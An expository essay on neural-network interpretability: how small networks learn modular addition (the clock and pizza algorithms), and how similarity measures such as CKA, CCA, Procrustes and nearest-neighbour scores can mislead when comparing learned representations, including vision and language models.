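The task suits the question because we know the right answer for all 3,481 pairs of numbers, and the networks are small enough for us to study their inner workings. They learn to answer almost perfectly, so a difference between two of them is unlikely to come from a missing sensor or a lack of capacity.

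### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer with n = 113. It learned a vector for each number, and these vectors arranged the numbers around several circles. On a circle with frequency f, the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πf/n. The network combined the positions of a and b using the identity

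cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. For each frequency, it then gave every possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is correct. This algorithm later became known as the "clock".

On a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the numbers next to it. With n = 59 and f = 1, the scores are 1 and 0.994. Different numbers are neighbours on different circles, so adding the scores from several circles widens the gap. The network used five frequencies, and the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores. Its predictions got much worse when any one of the five was removed, and improved when everything else was removed.

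### The pizza

The clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A transformer can do this with attention, which lets one input affect how much weight another gets. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained some transformers with n = 59 and constant attention, so the networks could only add the two vectors before passing them to their neurons. These networks also learned the task.

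Adding two points on a circle gives twice their midpoint. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. The neurons can double the angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for c is then roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues called this the "pizza", because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the disc. The extra factor makes the scores weak when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums differ. With n = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor can still be as low as 0.03. Numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't nearly opposite on another, so several circles together can solve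 the task.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. As they increased the strength of attention, networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza formula to the clock formula.

The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits, where a circuit is a group of neurons that together carry out a recognisable part of the computation. The pizza algorithm looked like a counterexample because a small change in architecture seemed to produce a different algorithm for the same data.

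### The same dispute about permutations

Researchers also disagreed about networks that learn to combine permutations. The network is given two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks store a matrix for each rearrangement and multiply the matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm is the clock. They found the same algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. The matrices a network learned varied with its random starting point.

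In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture and found almost no evidence of matrix multiplication. Instead, most neurons responded to cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that put object 4 in first place. Counting the cosets that two rearrangements share gives scores that correlate with those from the matrix formula, so the scores alone couldn't show which method the network used.

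Interventions gave better evidence. On the coset account, a neuron tests whether its two inputs cancel, so the sign of an uncancelled total shouldn't matter. Stander and colleagues made the neurons take the absolute value of negative totals instead of setting them to zero. Across 128 networks, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which the matrix account doesn't predict.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes structure that both studies had missed. The networks' weights contain small sets of vectors, and the matrices shuffle the vectors within each set. One such set has five vectors, one for each object. Each neuron's response to a rearrangement depends only on where the rearrangement sends one of these vectors, so it takes at most five values, one for each coset. Both studies had therefore described part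 of the same mechanism.

### One algorithm for clocks and pizzas

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed a description that covers both the clock and the pizza. It is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

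Since 59 is prime, a network can't split the problem in exactly this way, but it can do something similar. A neuron with frequency 3 might respond most strongly to 0 and almost as strongly to 20 and 39. These three numbers are spaced about a third of the circle apart. McCracken and colleagues call a set like this an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and combining several frequencies leaves one number.

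They also worked out how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network adds up the clock's scores for m randomly chosen frequencies. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough and give a lead of at least 0.5. If n were a hundred times larger, nine would be enough. In trained transformers and in simpler networks without attention, the number of frequencies did grow roughly as the logarithm of n. With n = 66, which has several divisors, networks of every design also tended to use frequencies corresponding to exact remainders.

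### The disc and the torus

Under this account, clocks and pizzas could be different ways of carrying out one algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argued that the two are nearly the same at a more detailed level too. They compared transformers with learned attention (supposedly clocks), transformers with constant attention (supposedly pizzas), and two designs without attention, one that adds the vectors for a and b and one that receives them side by side. They studied all the first-layer neurons with the same frequency as a group, rather than interpreting neurons one at a time.

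The total input to each of these neurons is approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are fixed for that neuron. If φ = ψ, this equals

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

If every neuron in the group has φ = ψ, the group depends on a and b only through the two sums in brackets. These sums are the coordinates of a point in a disc, which is twice the midpoint that the pizza algorithm uses. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the group depends on cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb separately. The first two give a position on one circle for a, and the last two give a position on another circle for b. All such pairs of positions form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

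Adding the two cosines and adding the two sines projects the torus onto the disc. With n = 59, this loses only the order of the two numbers, which doesn't affect their sum. But it also crowds pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on the circle around the disc's centre, where the pairs are harder to tell apart. No linear map turns the disc back into the torus, so the two encodings are not equivalent if we only treat encodings as the same when an invertible linear map relates them.

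Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points formed a disc. On the original account, the clock network should have had a circle at this stage. The network that added its input vectors also gave a disc. In the network that received them side by side, four directions each accounted for about 25% of the variation, as expected for a torus.

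They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. If φ = ψ, a neuron responds most strongly when a = b. They compared the distributions of these pairs between designs using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They made the same comparison for one of Zhong and colleagues' measures, which shows whether changing the vector for a affects the scores in the same way as changing the vector for b.

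| Designs compared | Difference in where neurons respond most | Difference in symmetry between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and constant attention | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Constant attention and adding | 0.10 | 1.27 |
| Learned attention and adding | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| Learned attention and side by side | 0.17 | 1.24 |
| Constant attention and side by side | 0.20 | 1.35 |
| Adding and side by side | 0.29 | 1.35 |

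The supposed clocks and pizzas are the most similar pair on both measures. Their difference is only about 12% of the largest difference on the first measure, but 57% on the second. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' claim that the two designs are nearly the same is therefore convincing for the first layer's geometry, but less so for how the scores respond to changes in the inputs.

### What still differs

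Even the difference of 0.03 is statistically significant. In transformers with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons also respond to a + b directly, as the clock requires. So these networks seem to contain some of the clock, although the disc is much more prominent.

The disc and the torus also differ in how they can fail. Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in each of two networks. Accuracy fell to zero in the network with constant attention when a and b differed by certain amounts, but didn't depend on the difference in the network with learned attention. Anyone pruning a network or predicting its errors would need to know this, even though both complete networks answer correctly.

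The torus is also sufficient. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if a network's φ and ψ are independent and random, its probability of answering correctly approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

The number of frequencies can also differ. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no learned input vectors used all 29 possible frequencies for n = 59. Earlier studies of networks with learned vectors had found between three and seven, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why the numbers differ.

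It is also unclear how many networks use circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a robust finding across studies, but only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, and at most 12% of the deeper ones, passed their test for circular input vectors. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The test may have missed some circles, because it looks for a single frequency in each main direction of variation, and a direction can mix two frequencies of similar strength.

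### How abstract a description should be

Comparing individual neurons exaggerated the disagreement between clocks and pizzas. But any two correct networks agree if the description is abstract enough. "It computes (a + b) mod 59" is true of the clock, the pizza and a lookup table with 3,481 entries, so a useful description has to exclude some ways of getting the right answer.

The approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem excludes the lookup table but is still very broad. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any neuron with a sine-wave response satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets. Most of the evidence for a common algorithm therefore comes from their experiments, which found that neurons do respond this way and that most designs need few frequencies.

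Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that universality may mean that networks learn either a universal shape or a linear projection of it. This is too broad unless they specify which projections count. One projection of the torus keeps a and discards b, and a network that used it couldn't add.

Wu and colleagues have a good way to test whether an explanation is too vague, which is to turn it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. For permutations of five objects, their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and the program ran three times as fast as checking every input. The earlier matrix and coset explanations gave no useful guarantee. Knowing only that a network "combines permutations correctly" wouldn't make the check faster. The test also shows that their own explanation is incomplete, since it gave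 weaker guarantees for the other 55%.

A better description can also remove a disagreement without being vaguer. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to need a more complicated algorithm than the clock, with nearly every frequency present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the algorithm looked complicated because researchers had arranged the numbers in the order suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers means adding their exponents, so when researchers order the numbers by exponent, they find a few clear frequencies again.

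### What the task determines

Researchers can avoid choosing a convenient description afterwards by working out from the task, before training, what networks should have in common. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) did this for tasks based on groups in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*. They looked for sets of directions that a network's input vectors could use, requiring each set to respect the task's symmetries and distinguish all the elements of the group. For permutations of five objects, two sets tie for smallest, each using 16 of the 120 available dimensions.

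Networks trained on different random samples of the data took very different amounts of time to learn the task but ended up in the same subspace. When Jeong and colleagues restricted the input vectors to one of the two smallest subspaces from the start, the median time to reach 95% accuracy on new examples fell from 64,050 training steps to 150. This is strong evidence that the subspace helps networks learn the general rule. But some of the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained also learned larger matrices, so networks don't always use only the smallest subspace.

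For addition with n = 59, the same reasoning leaves all 29 frequencies tied, because any one of them can distinguish all the numbers. If we relabel every number by multiplying it by 2 (mod 59), the addition table stays the same but the frequencies change places. Nothing in the task favors frequency 17 over frequency 3. If one network uses 17 and another uses 3, their disagreement is about something unnatural, even though the task determines the set of available frequencies.

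## What similarity measures miss

The researchers who disagreed about clocks and pizzas were able to study how their networks worked. Most networks are too large for that, so researchers often compare them with a similarity score instead. Under one popular formula, two learners can score 0.99 when each lacks half of the other's concepts, and 0.20 when they share all their concepts.

### Five measures

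Suppose two learners receive the same n inputs. Let X be a table of the first learner's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same kind of table for the second learner. Researchers usually centre both tables first by subtracting each column's average.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁. It then finds the best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A common score is the mean,

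(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρᵣ) / r.

CCA scores don't change under any invertible linear map of a learner's activations, even one that makes a concept a thousand times weaker. A direction that is mostly noise can therefore count as much as the main thing a learner represents. Projection-weighted CCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

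CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

The entries of XᵀY show how each column of X varies with each column of Y, and ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotations, reflections and changes in overall scale don't affect CKA, but changes in the relative strength of different concepts do.

For Procrustes distance, we scale both tables so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1, then rotate or reflect Y to bring it as close as possible to X. If Q is the rotation or reflection,

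d² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = 2 − 2 × (s₁ + s₂ + …).

The numbers s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of XᵀY, which measure how strongly matching directions in the two tables vary together. Their sum is a similarity score between 0 and 1. Procrustes distance ignores the same transformations as CKA but weights directions differently. CKA depends on the squares of the singular values (*Contravariance Theory*, 2026), so a match ten times as strong counts ten times as much in the Procrustes score and a hundred times as much in CKA.

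Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It measures the distance between every pair of inputs within each learner, ranks the distances, and correlates the two rankings:

RSA = correlation(ranks of distances in X, ranks of distances in Y).

It ignores anything that leaves the order of the distances unchanged.

The mutual nearest neighbours score looks only at which inputs are close together. If N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in X, and N_Y(i) is the same for Y, the score is the average over all inputs of

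|N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Counting shared neighbours ignores how far away those neighbours are and how the remaining inputs are arranged. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a stricter version in which a shared neighbour counts for less if its distance differs between the learners.

### Eight drawings

Let u, v and w be three concepts, each written as a list of n numbers, one per input. Each list has mean 0 and Euclidean length 1, and is uncorrelated with the other two. For example, the inputs could be eight drawings, one for each combination of large or small (u), red or blue (v), and round or square (w). Every number in the lists is then 1/√8 or −1/√8.

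In the first comparison, X = [√10 u, v] and Y = [√10 u, w]. Both learners represent size strongly, but the first also has a weak concept of colour and the second a weak concept of shape. The only nonzero entry of XᵀY is 10. XᵀX and YᵀY are both diagonal with entries 10 and 1, so each has norm √101. CKA is therefore 100/101, or about 0.99. The canonical correlations are 1 for size and 0 for the remaining pair, so their mean is 0.5.

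In the second comparison, X is the same and Y = [u, √10 v]. The learners share both concepts, but their relative strengths are reversed. Both nonzero entries of XᵀY are now √10, so CKA is 20/101, or about 0.20, while both canonical correlations are 1.

| Measure | One of two concepts shared | Both concepts shared |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CKA | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Procrustes score | 0.91 | 0.57 |
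| RSA | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

CKA misses a real disagreement in the first comparison and shows a false one in the second. The Procrustes score has the same errors, but they are less severe, and RSA hardly distinguishes the two cases.

The nearest-neighbour result reverses when k, the number of neighbours compared, changes. The first learner doesn't represent shape, so each drawing's closest neighbour in X differs from it only in shape. In the first comparison, the closest neighbour in Y differs only in colour, so with k = 1 the learners never agree. But in both learners, each drawing's three closest neighbours are the other drawings of the same size, so with k = 3 they always agree.

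Mean canonical correlation gives the right answer here because we know every direction is a concept. If v and w were faint random noise, the first pair would share every concept but still score 0.5.

### Weak directions can matter

How strongly a learner represents a concept can depend on how easy the concept is to compute, which weakens the defense of CKA that weak directions are unimportant. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes networks that had to output one hard feature, whether a sum was odd or even, together with one to four easy ones. The easy features always took up at least the two directions with the most variance. Each extra easy feature pushed the hard one into a weaker direction, although the networks still had to output it.

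Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much of a representation they could delete before a similarity measure detected the change. They took the last layer of BERT and removed its principal components (its directions in order of variance), starting with those of lowest variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the average difference between networks that differed only in their random starting point. As they removed components, they also tested how well a linear probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

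| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Projection-weighted CCA did best on this test but failed another. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two BERT networks with different starting points than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA and, to a lesser extent, Procrustes distance could distinguish differences between distant layers from differences due to the starting point.

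Deleting the strongest component has the opposite effect. *Geometric Stability* (2026) simulated components whose strength fell off as a power law. Removing only the first reduced CKA from 1 to 0.27 and Procrustes similarity to 0.39. A low CKA may therefore reflect a difference in a single dominant direction.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random noise until it had a nearly perfect similarity score with recordings from monkeys' brains. In one experiment, the monkeys had to attend to either colour or motion. Even when CKA was close to 1, a decoder identified the monkeys' task less accurately from the adjusted noise than from the real recordings. There is no general threshold for a "good" score, because the score needed to preserve most of the task information varied between datasets. For angular Procrustes,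 a rescaled version of the Procrustes score, it was about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.8 in another.

*Contravariance Theory* proves that a nearly perfect CKA guarantees a small Procrustes error and accurate linear prediction of one representation from the other. The results from the monkeys are consistent with this because the guarantee concerns total variance. In the first comparison of the drawings, Y predicts 91% of the variance in X but none of the variation in colour.

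### Scores that arise by chance

Even unrelated representations rarely score zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, calculated what to expect from independent, whitened representations, in which the units are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The covariance between a unit in X and a unit in Y is zero on average, but in a sample of n inputs it will be slightly above or below zero. Its square averages 1/(n − 1). If the learners have d_x and d_y units, the expected squared norm of the whole cross-covariance is

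d_x d_y / (n − 1).

This is the numerator of CKA, apart from a constant that cancels. For two Gaussian representations with d units each, measured on n inputs, dividing by the typical size of the denominator gives a chance score of roughly d/(n + d). With 768 units and 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43. The chance score is lower when a few directions dominate, as they often do in real networks, so the formula is only a rough guide.

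Nearest neighbours have a much lower baseline. If the learners are unrelated, each input's k neighbours in Y are a random selection from the other n − 1 inputs, so the expected score is

k / (n − 1).

This is about 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, at any network width. RSA also stays near zero, while mean canonical correlation is most inflated when there are about as many units as inputs.

The number of drawings affects how we should interpret the score. If we shuffle the rows of Y in the second comparison, CKA averages 121/(7 × 101), or about 0.17. The true score of 0.20 is barely higher, although the learners share both concepts. With a hundred drawings of each kind, the true score would still be 0.20, but the shuffled average would fall to about 0.0015.

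Width also inflates the scores of learners that have something in common. Suppose half of each learner's variance comes from a shared signal and half from its own noise. With unlimited inputs, CKA would be 0.25. Gröger and colleagues proved that with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the learners get wider. When there are far more units than inputs, every pair of inputs looks about equally unrelated in both learners, which makes CKA high.

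Searching for the best match between layers adds another bias. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average for the 12-layer networks and 3.5 for the 48-layer ones. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, which reduces the effect, but deeper networks still tend to get higher maximum scores by chance.

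### Calibrating a score

Gröger and colleagues correct both biases with a permutation test:

1. Calculate the similarity score, s, with the rows of X and Y correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that its activations belong to the wrong inputs, and calculate the score again. Repeat this K times. They recommend at least 200.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1).
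4. Sort all K + 1 scores and find the threshold τ that is 95% of the way up. With 200 shuffles, it is the 191st of 201.
5. Report a calibrated score of (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

For example, a raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.27. A perfect score stays at 1.

Reporting only the highest similarity score among many layer pairs inflates the result. To correct for this, researchers need to apply the same shuffle to every layer of one network, find the highest score again, and repeat this for each new shuffle. They then compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest result does not remove the inflation.

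Gröger and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 units. When the representations were independent, it wrongly detected similarity in at most about 5% of cases, as intended. When the researchers added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. In a separate test with unrelated networks of 2 to 128 layers, raw maximum scores rose with depth but calibrated ones stayed level. This correction matters for the evidence that vision and language models are converging.

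The test assumes that, if the learners are unrelated, any matching of inputs is as likely as any other. This assumption fails if, for example, the inputs include many frames from each of a few videos. Researchers then have to restrict the shuffling to preserve the groups. Calibration also doesn't make a measure sensitive to weak concepts. With enough drawings, the first comparison would pass the test easily, and its CKA would still be about 0.99.

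### Testing the measures on trained networks

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) evaluates 24 similarity measures with six tests, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two tests check whether networks that behave differently get lower similarity scores. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks with different training. The last checks whether similarity falls as layers get further apart.

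The table gives results for BERT on film reviews, then for ResNet18 on photographs. Higher scores are better, and 1 is perfect. Jaccard similarity, like mutual nearest neighbours, measures how much two sets of neighbours overlap.

| Test | Projection-weighted CCA | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.33, −0.02 | −0.06, 0.36 | −0.14, 0.21 | −0.23, 0.06 | 0.17, −0.11 |
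| Difference in predictions | −0.32, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.24 | 0.44, 0.12 | 0.54, 0.36 |
| True or random training labels | 0.27, 0.81 | 0.59, 1.00 | 0.49, 0.72 | 0.48, 0.75 | 0.35, 1.00 |
| Reliance on a planted shortcut | 0.32, 0.99 | 0.38, 1.00 | 0.43, 1.00 | 0.47, 1.00 | 0.64, 1.00 |
| Amount of distortion in training data | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.61, 0.90 | 0.52, 0.71 | 0.61, 0.98 | 0.39, 0.79 |
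| Distance between layers | 1.00, 0.11 | 0.96, 0.87 | 0.99, 0.55 | 0.96, 0.97 | 0.96, 0.55 |

No similarity measure did consistently well. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity ranked first for vision.

The shortcut test is the most relevant to concepts. Klabunde and colleagues added a feature to the training data that revealed the correct label, and varied how reliably it did so. Most measures easily separated the resulting image classifiers, but none of the 24 scored above 0.64 for BERT. So a measure that detects a difference in features in one kind of network may miss it in another.

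Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully control what the networks learned. They also tested only the last layer, except in the test that compared layers.

*Measuring the Measures* (2025) instead judged similarity measures by how well they separate known families of models. RSA did best. Among measures that fit a map between two models, performance fell as the maps became more flexible, from matching individual units to Procrustes to unrestricted linear prediction. However, families may differ in how they encode the same content, and a measure that ignores those differences will be worse at separating them, so this result doesn't mean that RSA is the best way to find missing concepts.

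### Planting a single difference

A more direct test is to change one concept and see whether a method can detect the change. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) used a model that describes bird photographs by their scores on 112 concepts, and compared the full list of scores with a copy that left out "spotted wing". The two were so alike that a standard method, which extracted the main concepts from each list separately, produced almost identical results unrelated to spots.

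Their own method looks for groups of images that one representation places close together and the other doesn't. It ranks each image's neighbours and gives more weight to changes in rank among the nearest, so a move from 1st to 101st counts much more than one from 500th to 600th. The groups it found in the full list contained only spotted wings, while those from the reduced list mixed spotted and plain wings.

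The method also worked on two networks trained on upright and upside-down digits. One had learned to give a digit the same label in both orientations, and the other had learned to give it different labels. The method showed that the first network placed upright 6s, 7s and 9s closer to their upside-down versions than the second did.

These examples are convincing, but the numerical comparison with other methods is less convincing because it measures how often a pair of images in a group is closer in one representation than in the other, which is almost exactly what the new method is designed to find. Kondapaneni and colleagues themselves warn against optimising this number directly.

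Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues compared individual concepts using sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation vector as a combination of a few learned features (*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, 2026). They generated artificial data in which some factors were common to all representations, some were shared by only a few, and others were private to one. When they rewarded the autoencoders for translating between representations, the autoencoders recovered the shared factors without erasing the private ones.

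With real models, however, successful translation didn't reliably mean that individual concepts matched. One representation as a whole may be predictable from another even if the two divide their content into different features. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) similarly notes that two layers can have high CKA but different features, or low CKA but related ones.

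### The choice of inputs

All five measures also depend on which inputs researchers choose. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) studied this with vowels, whose correct arrangement is known independently. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel on a plane, and standard signal processing can measure them from a recording. Khaous and Wisniewski used RSA to compare this plane with 27 representations of speech in 15 languages.

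Models trained on speech or other audio had a median score of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for simple sound spectra, which involve no learning. Untrained networks scored 0.50, and a model trained only on images scored 0.33. Without these controls, 0.85 might look like good evidence of learning, and 0.33 like evidence that the image model had learned something about vowels.

A list of the four lowest resonances scored only 0.76, although it contains the exact answer, the two resonances that define the plane. The other two resonances and a different way of measuring distance were enough to make the list score lower than a representation from which the answer has to be decoded.

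The trained models had an average advantage of 0.0545 over the simple spectra. Changing which vowels were compared, but not how many, moved this gap by an average of 0.146, while going from 5 vowels to 28 moved it by only 0.005. The rankings of the models held up under these changes, but the rankings of the languages didn't. Researchers should therefore check that a disagreement between two learners holds up on several reasonable sets of inputs before trying to explain it.

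### What a score can support

A high score that passes the permutation test shows that two learners respond to the chosen inputs in related ways. It is evidence that they share a particular concept only if losing that concept would lower the score. Researchers can check this by deleting the concept from a copy of one learner and comparing the copy with the original. If we delete colour from the first learner in the drawings example, the CKA between the original and the copy is still 0.995, so a CKA of 0.99 between two learners is no evidence that they share the concept of colour.

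A low similarity score shows that two learners match poorly even after allowing for the differences that the measure ignores. They may still have the same concepts, but at different strengths or in codes that only a nonlinear function can convert into each other. A positive control is to re-encode one learner's representation without removing anything, for example by changing the strengths of its concepts, and compare the result with the original. If that score is as low as the score between the two learners, the low score is no evidence that a concept is missing.

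Comparing mean canonical correlation with CKA can narrow down the cause. If mean canonical correlation is high on new inputs but CKA is low, the learners probably share most of their content but differ in how strongly they represent it. The reverse pattern means they share their strongest directions and differ on weaker ones. A probe for the disputed concept can then help show whether the weaker directions contain that concept or only noise.

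Researchers can also use controls with known answers to estimate how often a measure fails. The earlier probability calculation used a failure probability of 0.2 for each assumption behind a comparison, but only as an illustration. If a measure indicates disagreement for 20 out of 100 pairs of learners built to share a concept, its estimated failure rate is 0.2, at least for learners and concepts similar to those tested.

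## Vision and language models: one disagreement examined

Vision models learn only from pictures, and language models only from text. Researchers have compared them many times, using different measures, data and models, so they are a good case for examining why two learners might disagree.

### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. They then compared the models by mutual nearest neighbours with k = 10, treating each picture and its caption as the same item.

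The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of a vision model. The relationship was roughly linear, and scores reached about 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption shared, on average, between one and two neighbours out of ten. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues also explained why such different learners might agree. They imagined a world of separate events, each of which produces exactly one picture and one sentence. Suppose a learner makes the similarity of two observations, a and b, match

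log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together in time. The similarity is high when they occur together more often than chance would predict. Replacing every picture with its sentence leaves all of these probabilities the same, so a learner that sees only pictures and one that reads only sentences should arrive at the same similarities.

Evidence from colour gives this some support. Huh and colleagues roughly recovered the arrangement of colours that people perceive, both from which colours occur together in pictures and from which colour words occur together in text. But real captions leave out much of what a picture contains, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The argument therefore doesn't predict perfect agreement between real models.

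### How low is 0.16?

Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 meant strong agreement hidden by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) measured several other pairs on the same Wikipedia data. Some were the picture and text halves of a single system trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

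| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| A vision model and a language model trained separately (DINOv3 and Qwen3-8B) | 0.14 |
| The two halves of SigLIP 2 | 0.08 |
| The two halves of CLIP | 0.20 |
| The two halves of Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 0.22 |
| Two language models | about 0.5 |
| Two vision models | 0.54 |

A score of 0.16 is not low compared with the scores of systems trained to match pictures with captions. On two sets of pictures with better captions, separately trained models scored above 0.3, higher than both CLIP and SigLIP 2. A low score on this measure is therefore weak evidence that two models lack each other's concepts. Two vision models given identical pictures share only about half their neighbours, so we shouldn't attribute the whole gap between 0.16 and 1 to the difference between pictures and text.

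### What calibration removed

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 pairs of models and corrected the scores for network width and for the search over layers. Before the correction, similarity between vision and language models rose with language ability on every type of measure. The correction reduced the correlation between similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours.

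Much of the apparent growth in overall similarity therefore came from comparing larger networks. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the arrangement as a whole. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one. It is a weaker claim, because two models can agree about which items are neighbours and still differ in their overall arrangement.

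### What counts as local

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection. In a small collection, a picture's closest neighbours may not be very similar to it, because nothing more similar is available. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of collection size in *Back into Plato's Cave* by adding more items. With 15 million items, the score for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the score for k = 1 fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When they instead kept k at 1% of the collection as it grew, the score stayed about the same.

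Both results can be true of the same two models. Suppose a collection has 100 equally common categories, and both models place members of the same category together. Among cars, the vision model groups those in similar poses, while the language model groups those of the same make. Within each of the other categories, the two models also group members by features unrelated to each other.

With 1,000 items, each category has ten members, so an item's nine nearest neighbours are the rest of its category in both models, and the score for k = 9 is 1. With a million items, each category has 10,000 members, and each model selects nine of the other 9,999 by its own criterion. The score falls to 9/9,999, or about 0.0009, although neither model has changed. If k rises to 9,999, the score is 1 again.

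Gröger and colleagues called neighbours within the nearest 1% "local", and their finding holds at that scale. Koepke and colleagues argue that this scale is coarse, and that models can agree at it just by recognising the same broad categories. The nearest 1% of the 15 million items would be 150,000 items. On their view, convergence on a single representation would also require agreement about much closer neighbours, and this is where agreement collapses. They are right that 1,024 items are too few to test for this.

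The real models may agree on a little more than broad categories. If they ranked the nearest 1% of items independently, the score for k = 10 among 15 million items would be only about 0.00001. But in the examples Koepke and colleagues examined, most of the matches that remained in large collections were near-duplicates the team had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

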